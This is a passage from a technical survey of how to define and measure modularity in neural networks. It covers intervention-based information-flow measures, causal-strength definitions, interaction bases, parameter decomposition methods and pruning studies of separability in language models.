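The camp team's counterexample is a network that counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture on two separate tracks. The tracks have no connections between them, so the network is perfectly modular, but the two counts are correlated because ducks cast shadows. Suppose each track only reports whether it found anything, ducks appear in half the pictures, and the two reports agree 90% of the time, whether or not the duck track found a duck. The tracks then have a mutual information of 0.53 bits, although neither sends the other any information.

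Subtracting the information that B and C both share with the input, A, does not correct for this, because in an ordinary network the result is always zero, whatever the wiring. The information common to all three is I(B;C) − I(B;C|A), where I(B;C|A) is the information B and C still share once A is known. The input determines every activation in such a network, so I(B;C|A) is zero and the information common to all three is the whole of I(B;C).

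This is wrong whenever B does some work for C. In the team's example, A is the number 345,789, B divides it by three, and C adds the result to A to get 461,052. C uses what it receives from B, even though B's result could have been worked out from A. If Christine factorises a twelve-digit number and tells Bob the answer, Bob learns something, even though the answer followed from a number he already had. Information theory treats anything that follows from the data as already known, but a network has to compute it.

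### Setting activations instead of observing them

The team's solution was to make B's signal unpredictable. The experimenter first runs the network over the training data as usual and records how often B takes each value. She then runs it again, but on each input sets B to a value drawn from those recorded frequencies, regardless of what the input is, and observes C. Write P(c|do(B=b)) for the probability that C takes the value c when she sets B to b. The proposed measure is

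Σ P(b) P(c|do(B=b)) log₂ [ P(c|do(B=b)) / P(c) ]

This is the second formula for mutual information, with an intervention in place of an observation. In the earlier example, Bob knows how often Christine gives each answer but not which numbers lead to which answers. The measure is correctly zero on the duck-and-shadow network, because intervening on the duck track does not affect the shadow track.

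The measure also avoids two faults of the weight graph. Scaling a neuron's activations doesn't change the measure, as long as the buckets scale with them. If two neurons in B always have equal activations and feed C through weights of 5 and −5, their signals still cancel when the experimenter sets both neurons to values that occurred together on some input.

### Three networks small enough to check by hand

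The team reported that the formula gave the right answers in a coin-toss thought experiment, but the team had not tried it on anything more complicated. Some very small networks expose a fault in the formula. The calculations below are not the team's, but anyone can check them from the formula. In each network, A is 0 or 1 with equal probability and B copies A, so the networks differ only in C.

Suppose C also copies A, and no wire runs from B to C. B and C always agree, so their mutual information is 1 bit. Setting B has no effect on C, so P(c|do(B=b)) = P(c) = ½, and the proposed measure is 0. This is the correct value, since the example has the same structure as the duck-and-shadow case.

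If C copies B, their mutual information is again 1 bit. Setting B to b makes C equal to b with certainty, whereas P(c) is ½. The logarithm of 1 ÷ ½ is 1, so the proposed measure is also 1 bit.

Now let C be A XOR B, so C is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they agree. In normal running they always agree, so C is always 0 and has no mutual information with any variable. But C depends on B, because flipping B alone flips C. When the experimenter sets B without regard to A, C is 1 half the time. The formula then contains the term ½ log₂(½ / P(C=1)), where P(C=1) is the probability in normal running. That probability is zero, so the measure is infinite.

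This can't be right, because B has only two values and so cannot send more than one bit at a time. Nor does the problem depend on an exact zero. If B miscopied A on one input in a thousand, P(C=1) would be 0.001 and the measure would be about 4 bits. Some algebra shows where the excess comes from. Let P\*(c) be the average of P(c|do(B=b)) over the usual frequencies of B. The proposed measure is the sum of two parts:

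Σ P(b) P(c|do(B=b)) log₂ [ P(c|do(B=b)) / P\*(c) ] + Σ P\*(c) log₂ [ P\*(c) / P(c) ]

The first term is how much C reveals about the value of B. The second is how far the whole experiment moves C from its normal behaviour, whatever the value of B, and it is the term that becomes infinite.

Replacing P(c) with P\*(c) in the original formula removes the second part, but the XOR network then scores 0. When A is random, C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever B is, so C alone gives no information about B. If the experimenter also holds A fixed, C reveals B exactly, and the result is 1 bit. She must still draw B independently of A, because otherwise fixing A would leave B with only one possible value.

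The original formula also fails on the team's own arithmetic example. Suppose A is a random multiple of three, 3k. Then B is k, and C is 4k, always a multiple of four. When the experimenter sets B to the value m from another input, C becomes 3k + m, which is usually not a multiple of four. C therefore takes values that never normally occur, and the measure is infinite unless the buckets are coarse enough to group these values with ones that do.

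### Two earlier definitions

Researchers who study causality in general had already met these difficulties. In *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2006; journal version 2008), Ay and Polani compare their method to tracing water in a river. A hydrologist adds a dye that the river does not normally contain and looks for it downstream. Similarly, Ay and Polani set a variable to random values that are independent of the rest of the system and look for their effects.

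With nothing else held fixed, their information flow from B to C is the camp team's formula with P\*(c) in place of P(c), so it is never infinite. It can distinguish systems that look identical to an observer. In one example, two processes start in opposite states, and at every step each either copies the other's last state or flips its own. Both versions produce the same alternating zeros and ones, but the flow is 1 bit when the processes copy each other and 0 when they don't interact. Transfer entropy, an older measure based on how much the past of one process helps predict the other, is 0 for both.

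Ay and Polani also let the experimenter impose values on other variables. In another of their examples, W is a random bit, X and Y copy it, and Z is X XOR Y. Z is always 0, but if the experimenter imposes a value on Y, the flow from W to Z is 1 bit. Imposing A does not help with the third tiny network, however. Their formula gives B the distribution it has once A is imposed. Since B copies A, B then has only one possible value, so the flow from B to C is 0 even when C copies B. The flow between parts of any ordinary neural network is also 0 if the experimenter imposes the whole input.

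Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, object that Ay and Polani's flow with A imposed depends on whether A causes B or B causes A, even if the observed frequencies are the same. In their view, the strength of the wire from B to C should depend only on how C responds to its direct inputs and how often those inputs occur together. They also require that the strength equal the mutual information between B and C when B is the only influence on C, and that removing wires of zero strength leave the causal diagram correct.

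In their definition, the wire is cut and the loose end is fed random values drawn with B's usual frequencies. For example, a vaccine may work less well in old people, who also ask for it more often. Cutting the wire from a patient's decision to the infection amounts to giving the same number of doses to patients chosen at random. The strength of the wire is the relative entropy between the probability distributions before and after the cut. This is the average, over the states that normally occur, of the logarithm of each state's probability before the cut divided by its probability after.

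The definition is simpler in a network with no randomness of its own. For each input, let q be the probability that C stays the same when the value it receives from B is replaced with B's value on a randomly chosen input. The strength is the average of log₂(1/q) over all inputs. If C copies A, C always stays the same, so the strength is 0. If C copies B or is A XOR B, C stays the same half the time, so the strength is 1 bit. The strength can't be infinite, because B's original value is always among the possible replacements.

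| Measure, in bits | C = A | C = B | C = A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Camp team's measure | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| Ay and Polani, nothing imposed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ay and Polani, A imposed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A held fixed, B drawn independently | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Janzing and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ay (2021) argues in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* that conditional mutual information often misses causal flows because it conditions on distinctions unrelated to the channel under study. He proposes a version that uses only distinctions tied to that channel.

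### Why the strengths of wires do not add up

The Q score and the n-cut both add up the strengths of links. Strengths measured in information can't be added this way, as Janzing and colleagues show with two examples. In the XOR network, the wires from A and B each have a strength of 1 bit, but together they also have a strength of 1 bit, not 2. In the other example, a sender copies one bit onto three wires and the receiver takes the majority value. Cutting any one wire changes nothing, so each has a strength of 0, but all three together have a strength of 1 bit.

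Researchers who test one component at a time can therefore miss a channel. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) raises this problem for interpretability in general: if each of several causes is sufficient by itself, removing one has no visible effect. This means that no fixed table of link strengths exists for a clustering algorithm to use, so researchers looking for modules have to measure each partition separately.

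The result also depends on how several wires are cut at once. Janzing and colleagues feed an independent replacement signal into the loose end of each cut wire. In the XOR network this is necessary, because two matching replacements would leave C at 0 and the cut would seem to have no effect. But if two neurons in the same group cancel each other with weights of 5 and −5, independent replacements would no longer cancel, and the definition would count an exchange that never happens. The definition also counts every copy of a signal, so if B sends the same bit to ten neurons in C, the total is 10 bits.

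Treating each group as a single variable removes both problems. One then replaces all of B's activations with those from one other input and checks whether the state of C as a whole changes. Of the definitions considered here, this adaptation of Janzing and colleagues comes closest to what the camp team wanted, at least when information flows only from B to C.

### From exchange to a modularity score

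To get a score for a whole network, the team suggested measuring the exchange for every way of dividing the network into two groups. One would adjust the results for the fact that very small groups naturally send little, although the team did not say how. The division with the least exchange gives the two modules, and the score is

modularity = average exchange over all divisions / minimum exchange

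If every division exchanges the same amount, the score is 1. If a typical division exchanges 20 bits and the best one exchanges only 2, the score is 10. If the best division exchanges nothing, the score is infinite, which matches the team's idea of perfect modularity.

A single silent neuron also makes the score infinite. If one group consists of a neuron that never fires and the other contains everything else, the two exchange nothing, so the minimum is zero. Multiplying the exchange by a factor for group size cannot help, because the result is still zero. The remedy would be to remove silent neurons first or set a minimum group size. This is awkward because the proposal rejects weight-based measures partly on the grounds that silent neurons distort them.

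The score applies only to divisions into two groups. One could look for smaller modules by dividing each group again, but the team had no rule for when to stop and referred readers to Fowler's work on the number of groups.

### Practical objections

A network of n neurons has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 divisions into two groups, or about 6 × 10²⁹ for a hundred neurons. The team knew this was too many to measure, so it proposed estimating the average from a random sample and finding the minimum with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best divisions found so far and varies them. Sampling should work for the average, but the minimum is harder to find, and a search that misses the best division will make the network look less modular than it is. For most of the search, the team considered replacing Q with the number of dimensions of the channel between two groups, which would take less computation.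 It thought one could get this number from the second derivatives of the network's output. It also thought one should find the right definition before worrying about how much computation it requires.

A commenter asked how to estimate the distribution of activations in a large group of neurons, since estimating high-dimensional distributions is hard. A team member replied that activations have no true distribution independent of the chosen inputs. The training data are the natural choice because the network was fitted to them. The team would therefore record the activations over roughly one pass through the training data and count how often each value occurs.

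This avoids one statistical problem but creates another, because ten neurons with ten buckets each have ten billion possible states. In a training set of 60,000 images, many images will produce a state that no other image produces. Interventions will then repeatedly put C into states that never occurred in normal running, and the team's formula will be infinite, as it was for the XOR network. The method of Janzing and colleagues stays finite, but if every replacement moves at least one neuron in C into another bucket, q is 1/60,000 and the result is 15.9 bits, whether B's influence on C is large or small. The result then depends mainly on the size of the training set. Coarser buckets would help, but the answer would depend on how one chooses them.

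Setting B without regard to the input also puts the network into combinations of activations that never occur in normal running. The team was least certain about how to choose the values for B. An example from Ay and Polani shows how much such combinations can affect the measured flow. Z receives two signals, X and Y, which are always equal in normal running. In one version, Z copies X regardless of Y. In another, Z copies X when the two are equal and picks at random when they differ. The versions behave identically in normal running, but the flow from X to Z with Y imposed is 1 bit in the first and 0.31 bits in the second. Training adjusts a network only on the states it reaches, so its behaviour in other states may be partly accidental, and the measure would include that accidental behaviour.

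Another commenter was uneasy about pushing a system close to general intelligence out of its normal range, and suggested training a second network to predict some activations from others. This would be safer, but it would measure shared information, so the duck and shadow tracks would again seem to communicate. Unusual states also can't be avoided altogether, because some dependencies don't show up without them. In the XOR network, C never changes during normal operation, and only an intervention reveals that it depends on B.

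As with silent neurons, how far to go beyond normal conditions depends partly on the purpose of the measurement. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the actual influence of a variable, given the values it usually takes, from the influence it could have if someone chose its values to send as much information as possible. They prefer to measure actual influence because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate. But a channel that carries almost no information on the training data could carry a lot on other inputs, and a measure of actual influence would not reveal this.

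The team was also unsure what to do when B and C each extend over several layers. An early neuron in B may send a signal to C, which may send one back to a later neuron in B. Setting all of B at once overwrites whatever C sent back. Cutting wires suits this case better because one can cut every wire between B and C, in both directions, and leave the wiring inside each group intact. But C is then no longer a single variable that only receives signals, and the problem of counting the same bit several times returns.

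The team planned to try its measure on some extremely simple networks, but no test on those or larger networks seems to have been published. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, the closest experimental work, is older and uses a different method, grouping units either by how they respond to changes in the input or by how changes in their activations affect the output. The choice would matter in the network that counts ducks and shadows. Neurons on the two tracks respond to many of the same pictures, so the input-based method might well group them together, while the output-based method would separate them because they affect different counts.

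## What the parts are: neurons, feature directions or components of the weights

The Q score, the n-cut and the camp team's information measure all assign each neuron to exactly one module. If one neuron serves several features, a search over such groupings may miss real modules, however good the measure is. The camp team came to suspect this and considered defining modules as sets of directions in activation space instead. Researchers have since tried using directions, and also splitting up the weights.

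### Two separate computations in two neurons

Suppose a network tracks a temperature t and a humidity u with two neurons, whose activations are h₁ = t + u and h₂ = t − u. Two neurons in the next layer then compute

k₁ = 2h₁ + h₂

k₂ = h₁ + 2h₂

Every neuron in the first layer affects every neuron in the second. The best division into two groups puts h₁ with k₁ and h₂ with k₂, and its n-cut is 0.67. Interventions also make the two groups look connected, because setting h₁ changes both k₁ and k₂.

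But substituting t and u gives k₁ = 3t + u and k₂ = 3t − u. The layer triples the temperature and passes on the humidity unchanged, and neither affects the other. We can show this by rotating the axes of each layer by 45 degrees, so that one axis measures the sum of the two neurons and the other their difference. The graph then has only two links, one of strength 3 between the sums and one of strength 1 between the differences, so its n-cut is 0.

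Rotation does not always work this well. In the residual stream, layers mostly add vectors, so the original axes matter little, but inside a layer each neuron applies a function to its own total. Suppose the neurons in the second layer replace negative values with zero. If t is 1 and u is 4, then k₁ is 7 and k₂ is 0 instead of −1. The sum is 7 instead of 6, so the humidity has affected the temperature reading. The two computations are separate only on inputs where neither total is negative.

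A rotation also provides only as many axes as there are neurons. Two neurons can represent five features in superposition, but no rotation can give each of the five its own axis.

### The Local Interaction Basis

Lucius Bushnaq, a member of the camp team, later worked on a method that looks for suitable axes automatically. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) assume that a layer has no more features than neurons, but the features need not line up with the neurons.

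The method first runs the network over a dataset, subtracts the average activations, and finds the principal components of each layer. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The method then drops the directions with almost no variance and rescales the others so that the activations have a variance of 1 along each.

It then checks what the next layer responds to. Starting at the output and working backwards, it computes a table of derivatives for every input, called the Jacobian:

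Jᵢⱼ = ∂(feature i in the next layer) / ∂(direction j in this layer)

The method stacks the tables for all inputs and applies singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions ordered by the size of their effect on the next layer. It uses these directions as the new axes, dropping those with almost no effect, even if the activations vary a lot along them, and scaling the rest by the size of their effect. For a single input, these axes give the sparsest possible links between the two layers, but Bushnaq and colleagues have not proved that the same holds for a whole dataset.

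In the two-neuron example, if t and u are independent and have equal variance, h₁ and h₂ are also uncorrelated with equal variance, so the principal components could point in any direction. But the next layer responds three times as strongly to the sum of h₁ and h₂ as to their difference, so the Jacobian identifies the correct axes.

Finally, the method builds a graph with one node for each new direction. It measures the strength of each link with integrated gradients, which add up the effect of one feature on another as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. It then deletes the weakest links for as long as the network stays accurate. The clustering algorithm weights each remaining link by log(E/ε), where E is the link's strength and ε is the strength of the weakest link needed to keep the network accurate, and looks for the partition with the highest Q score. The researchers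 would have preferred modules that one can disconnect by removing only a few nodes, but finding these takes a lot of computation, so they used Q as an approximation. The method thus keeps one of the measures that the camp team criticised, but applies it to interactions measured while the network runs instead of to raw weights.

### Clearer results on small networks than on language models

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Such networks tend to represent numbers as waves of several frequencies, which should interact little with one another, so the method would ideally find one module for each frequency. In one network, the modules mostly separated the frequencies, but the researchers had picked this network as their simplest case and tuned a setting of the clustering algorithm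 for it. The modules in the other networks were less clear, and the researchers concluded that the module search was unreliable.

The new basis gave mixed results. In the middle layers of the five networks, around 14 principal components seemed irrelevant to the output, compared with 3 directions in the new basis. The new basis needed fewer links than the principal components across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the other layer in only three.

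The method did better on small image classifiers, where the new basis always needed fewer links than the principal components. It also found one direction in each layer that carried almost all of the distinction between animals and vehicles. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the researchers had interpreted it correctly. These classifiers were only somewhat better than a simple method that works directly on pixels, so they may have had little complicated structure to find.

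On two language models, GPT2-small and the much smaller TinyStories-1M, the method failed in its main aim. In GPT2-small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but the others were no easier to interpret than principal components. Deleting 80 to 95% of the links in either basis raised the loss by no more than 0.1, but the remaining links were still too dense to make sense of, and the researchers found no evidence of modules.

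This does not show that language models lack modules. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their assumption was wrong and that language models have more features than a layer has dimensions. If so, no set of perpendicular axes could have separated the features.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Sparse dictionary learning can find more features than there are neurons. It represents activations using a large set of directions, only a few of which are active on any given input. But the number of features it finds depends partly on how many the researcher allows, because a larger set can split one broad feature into several narrow ones. It also describes the activations without showing which weights produced them.

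Four of the researchers behind the Local Interaction Basis therefore turned to the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argue that training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, so it is natural to look for them there. Write all the weights as one long vector θ. The aim is to find vectors of the same length, called parameter components, that add up to it:

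θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

A single weight can be split among several components, so the components don't divide the weights into separate sets. In the two-neuron example, the four weights 2, 1, 1 and 2 are the sum of one component with the weights 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5 and another with 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The first component acts only on the temperature and the second only on the humidity, although both use all four connections. When the humidity u is 0, deleting the second component doesn't change the output.

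There are endless ways to write a vector as a sum, so Braun and colleagues impose three requirements. The components must be faithful, meaning that they add up to the original weights. Otherwise they could describe a different network that behaves the same way. The network should need as few of them as possible to process any one input. Each component should also be simple, because otherwise the whole network could count as a single component.

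They count a component as simple if it has low rank and involves few layers. A table of weights has rank one if it can be written as uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors. Given an input x, it outputs u(v·x), which is u scaled by how far x points along v. The rank of any other table is the smallest number of rank-one tables that add up to it.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition uses derivatives to estimate how much each component of the weights contributes to the output on a given input. It keeps the components with the highest estimates, runs the network with only those, and trains them to reproduce the original output. The training loss also penalises complicated components and any difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.

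### Tests on networks with known mechanisms

Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network stored 5 features in 2 dimensions and another stored 40 in 10. The method found a component for each feature, whereas singular value decomposition could have found at most 2 components in the first network and 10 in the second. The average cosine similarity between the components and the true weights was above 0.99 in both networks, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But the components were about 11% too small in the first network and 6% too small in the second.

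Another network had to compute y = x + max(x, 0) separately for each of 100 inputs, using only 50 neurons. The method found components for all 100 functions. When the researchers deleted a random half of the components, the effect was usually small if the components responsible for the active inputs remained, and large if they were deleted. But some components also helped compute a second function. This happened more often when the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers, although the method could still find components that spanned both.

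The method needed too much memory for realistic networks, since every component took as much memory as the network itself. Users also had to choose in advance how many components to keep, and a poor choice could ruin the result. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the memory needed by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so this still allows for superposition.

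They also replaced the derivatives with a direct test of whether the network needs a subcomponent. A second, smaller network predicts a number g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength. If g is 0, training multiplies it by a random number between 0 and 1, and the output should stay the same. In general the multiplier is

m = g + (1 − g)r

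where r is random and lies between 0 and 1. The training loss penalises high values of g, so the second network has to mark as many subcomponents as possible as unnecessary.

Random multipliers test many combinations of deletions. This matters because two subcomponents may cancel each other, so that deleting both changes nothing but deleting only one changes the output. Both should then count as necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms in all of the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones that the first method worked poorly on.

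*Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, a related method, also looks for directions in weight space. It reconstructs derivatives on individual inputs instead of the weights themselves (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025).

### A small language model

Random deletions were too weak a test for language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents to delete, and found they could make the output worse than random. They therefore made this search part of the training and called the resulting method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

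They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, of which 28 million lie outside the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (July 2026) still gave this as the scale the approach had reached. The model is small even compared with GPT2-small, which has 12 layers. VPD used 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents available to it. On average, the model needed 205 of those 9,972 (2.1%) at each token.

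These few subcomponents come close to reproducing the model's behaviour, which would not be possible if the model used all of its machinery on every token. There is still a clear loss of quality. Running only the subcomponents marked as necessary raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute. Some of the subcomponents marked as unnecessary also matter in combination. In a search for a damaging combination, the divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320 steps.

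More encouragingly, the number of subcomponents VPD uses does not depend on how many the researcher allows. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the limit from half to four times the original, and VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time (counted slightly differently from the figure above). Two methods that decompose activations, by contrast, used more features whenever they were allowed more. The VPD result suggests that the subcomponents reflect something in the network, and not just the researcher's settings.

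The subcomponents can also span several parts of the architecture. Attention layers contain several heads, which determine in parallel which tokens each token draws information from, and researchers have often treated each head as a unit. In this model, one pair of subcomponents made several heads attend to recent tokens. Deleting one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while deleting any other subcomponent of the same kind had little effect. A partition that assigned each head to one group would have divided this mechanism.

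Later work has tried to reduce the compute the approach needs and make it easier to interpret. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* recovers only the mechanisms a network uses on a chosen set of data, which takes much less compute than decomposing the whole network. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) ties each component more closely to the activations it reads and writes.

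### More circuits than neurons

Parameter decomposition allows different computations to share neurons, and in theory they may have to share a great many. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a construction that fits 64 small circuits into layers of only 21 neurons, which is possible because only one circuit is active at a time. No partition of the neurons can separate all 64 circuits, because each circuit would need at least one neuron of its own in each layer. A rotation cannot separate them either, because it provides only 21 axes per layer.

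It is unclear how often trained networks do this. The toy network with 100 functions and 50 neurons seems to be an example. But Braun and colleagues were unsure whether it relied on only a few inputs being active at once, as true computation in superposition does, so they called it "compressed computation".

Circuits that share neurons also disturb one another slightly. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add either 0.001 or −0.001 to some result, at random. Their contributions mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.1. But if someone deletes all the circuits with negative contributions, the remaining 5,000 or so add up to about 5. By a strict test, the network would then seem to need the inactive circuits, even though it barely uses them.

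VPD reduces this problem by applying the same deletions to every input in a batch, so that the search cannot exploit the noise on each input separately. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how robust a decomposition should be. In practice, they suggest requiring robustness to the deletions researchers might actually want to make. Whether two circuits count as separate would then depend partly on what researchers plan to do with them.

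Overlapping circuits can also be hard to tell apart. The 64 circuits in the construction fall into groups of eight that share a source or target neuron, and the weights of each group add up to a matrix of rank one. Splitting such a group into separate subcomponents would not reduce the number that are active, because one is active either way, so a method that only minimises this number would not favour the split. VPD therefore adds a term that gives a larger penalty to one subcomponent active half of the time than to two that are each active a quarter of the time. Some decompositions still showed signs of the problem, with a single subcomponent that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations.

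### Is a component of the weights a module?

If the units are neurons, a module is a region of the network that one can draw a boundary around. If the units are directions, a module is a set of directions, and it may involve every neuron in a layer. If the units are components of the weights, a module is a set of components that the network uses only on some inputs, and it may share all of its neurons and connections with other modules.

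A rank-one subcomponent is usually too small to be a module. Each one lies within a single matrix, and the language model needs about 205 of them to process one token. A full parameter component, which can combine subcomponents from several layers, is a more plausible candidate, but researchers first have to work out which subcomponents belong together. They already knew this for the toy networks. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a clustering method that groups subcomponents that the network tends to need at the same time. They rarely used it, because they found most subcomponents interpretable on their own, and they did not tune it carefully. The method also compares subcomponents only at the same token, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts work on different tokens.

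Even a well-tuned version might not find modules, because parts can be needed at the same time without exchanging information. In the camp team's network that counts ducks and shadows, the two tracks exchange nothing, but both are needed whenever a picture contains a duck and its shadow, so clustering by use could group them together. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that networks are modular in the sense of having distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. Two unconnected networks that both run on every input would not be modular in that sense, but they would be perfectly modular by the camp team's definition.

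The three requirements also do not limit how much the components interact when several are active. Bushnaq and colleagues speculate that components which can be deleted in any combination cannot interact very much. Some preliminary measurements suggest this too, but the evidence is far from conclusive.

An editing experiment gives a rough idea of how independent the subcomponents are. The researchers chose a subcomponent involved in predicting emoticons and changed its output so that the model would put an "o" after the eyes. The edit worked, with some side effects on other predictions. Fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects on nearby text but more on text in general. The researchers deliberately picked a favourable case, so the experiment shows that editing a single subcomponent is possible,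 but not that subcomponents are usually independent.

The difference between components being used together and exchanging information is especially important when looking for a world model and a planner. An agent would probably use both whenever it plans, so a method that groups components by when they are active could merge the two, even if only a narrow channel connected them.

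## Modularity as separable function

Suppose researchers remove a part of a network and measure how much accuracy the network loses on two tasks, A and B. If it loses a lot on A and almost nothing on B, this may be because only A depends on the part, or because A is more fragile and any damage would affect it first. To rule out the second explanation, the researchers can look for another part whose removal has the opposite effect, or remove the same number of neurons at random and check whether accuracy falls about equally on both tasks.

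Separability is the extent to which one can remove an ability from a network and keep the rest. Any measurement of it depends on the removal method as well as the network, because an imprecise method will damage other abilities too, even if they are separate in the network.

### Topics and steps

A newspaper might have a sports desk, a politics desk and a printing department. Each desk covers one topic, while the printers do one step of the work for every topic. The paper would lose only its sports pages if the sports desk stayed at home, but it could not be published at all without the printers. An outsider who compared the effects on different pages would conclude that the sports desk is specialised and the printers are not, although printing is at least as separate a job as sports reporting.

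Lucius Bushnaq made a similar distinction in a comment on the SERI MATS study of Meta's OPT models. To test whether different modules deal with different kinds of prompt, he suggested recording which attention heads and other layers become unusually active or quiet when the topic changes, much as a brain scan shows different regions responding to pictures and sounds. He added that this would not test for modularity in general, because a network might have different modules for different steps in processing the same kind of prompt.

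A world model and a planner would be modules of this kind. To separate them by removing parts of a network, researchers would need tasks that require different steps, such as describing a chess position and choosing a move. Nearly all experiments on language models have compared topics instead.

### Ten texts in two OPT models

The OPT study appeared in September 2022 and covered models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers gave both models ten texts: four articles from the news site Vox, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. They recorded each layer's output vectors at ten token positions in every text and compared the vectors by cosine similarity:

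cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.

In the smaller model, most attention outputs were similar in the first layer and dissimilar in the middle layers. In the layers near the end, the outputs for the machine-learning papers resembled one another, as did those for the Linux kernel code. The larger model behaved similarly. One coordinate of its residual stream separated the texts clearly, but the others the researchers plotted did so less clearly. The outputs for the Vox articles had little in common, which suggested that the similarities came more from subject matter than from style. The researchers found no strong evidence for or against modules. They also looked for a narrow channel inside the network but did not find one.

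Cosine similarity could not have answered the question. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and prose produces the activations (1, 1) while code produces (1, −1). The cosine similarity is 0, but both neurons are active for both kinds of text. A similarity of 0 shows that two texts use different neurons only if activations cannot be negative, and the vectors in this study could have negative entries. High similarity is also ambiguous, because one coordinate with a very large value in every text would make all the vectors point in nearly the same direction.

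### Pruning away the ability to code

In his pruning study of 2023, Pochinkov used OPT and Galactica, another family of Meta models, and checked how often they predicted the next token correctly in code and in the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. For each neuron in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, he calculated

score = (share of code tokens that activate it) / (share of Pile tokens that activate it)

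He removed the neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores for the damaged model, and repeated this many times. The repetition matters because other parts of a model sometimes take over a function after the original part is removed. He also did the opposite, pruning the model to keep its ability to code and lose its other abilities. As a baseline, he removed neurons at random.

To summarise the results, he plotted accuracy on code against accuracy on the Pile as the pruning went on. If each removal hurts both equally, the points lie on a diagonal line. Pochinkov scaled the area under the curve so that the diagonal has an area of 1, and defined

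separability = 100% × |1 − area|

This is 0% for the diagonal and 100% if the model loses all of one ability before it loses any of the other.

Code and general text were about 65–75% separable in the larger models and 45–65% in the smaller ones. Python and other code were less separable, at 20–35% in the larger models and 0–20% in the smaller ones. In the smallest models, targeted removal was barely better than random removal.

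Different results can produce the same separability score, so a score of 70% does not mean that Pochinkov removed 70% of the ability to code. Suppose, in a simple case that is not from his study, that pruning takes a model in a straight line to a point where it keeps a share x of its general accuracy and a share y of its accuracy on code, and then in a straight line to zero. The scaled area is 1 + y − x, so the separability is x − y. A model could score 70% by keeping 90% of its general accuracy and 20% of its accuracy on code, which would be a useful result. It could also score 70% if it lost the last of its ability to code when its general accuracy had fallen to 70%, which would leave it badly damaged.

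Pochinkov called the measure flawed because it compares the curve with an ideal diagonal rather than with the random removals he carried out. It also gives weight to late stages of pruning, when the model is hardly usable, and he thought that focusing on the early stages might give worse results. However, the Pile contains code, so code may be more separable from other text than he measured.

Pruning the feed-forward layers separated the abilities better than pruning the attention layers. Pochinkov tentatively concluded that feed-forward layers are more task-specific and attention layers more general. His method may partly explain the difference, because he scored only the attention heads' outputs and ignored the computation that determines which tokens they attend to. He also had no obvious way to measure the heads' importance and tried several.

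### A vision transformer and Mistral 7B

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, extended the method to an image classifier and the language model Mistral 7B. They scored each feed-forward neuron by dividing its average absolute activation on the target data by its average absolute activation on general data. (The paper prints the inverse of this ratio, but its results make sense only with the ratio given here.) For Mistral, they removed the highest-scoring neurons until accuracy on the target text had fallen by about 20%, which required removing 3.4% of the neurons on average.

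The table shows the accuracy remaining after each removal, as a percentage of the original accuracy. StackExchange is a group of question-and-answer sites, PhilPapers is a collection of philosophy papers, and EuroParl is the proceedings of the European Parliament.

| Text tested | Code neurons removed | Biology neurons removed | StackExchange neurons removed | PhilPapers neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
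| Code | 78 | 100 | 76 | 97 |
| Biology | 99 | 78 | 98 | 94 |
| StackExchange | 86 | 99 | 77 | 98 |
| PhilPapers | 97 | 97 | 95 | 78 |
| EuroParl | 99 | 97 | 97 | 44 |

Code and biology separate well in both directions, so neither is simply more fragile than the other. Removing the StackExchange neurons damaged code as much as it damaged StackExchange, while removing the code neurons had a smaller effect on StackExchange. EuroParl had the worst result. Removing the neurons chosen for philosophy cut its accuracy by more than half, while removing the neurons chosen for EuroParl itself left it at 78%. Some philosophy papers are not in English, so the philosophy neurons may include some that the model needs for other languages, but this is a guess.

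Related abilities sometimes suffered together. Removing neurons chosen for medical papers from PubMed Central reduced accuracy on professional medicine exam questions to 65% of its original level. In the image classifier, many neurons associated with insects were also associated with other invertebrates. When the researchers aimed for an 80% loss of accuracy on one class of images instead of 50%, the removals became much less selective. They suspected that the attention layers, which they left intact, still carried a strong signal.

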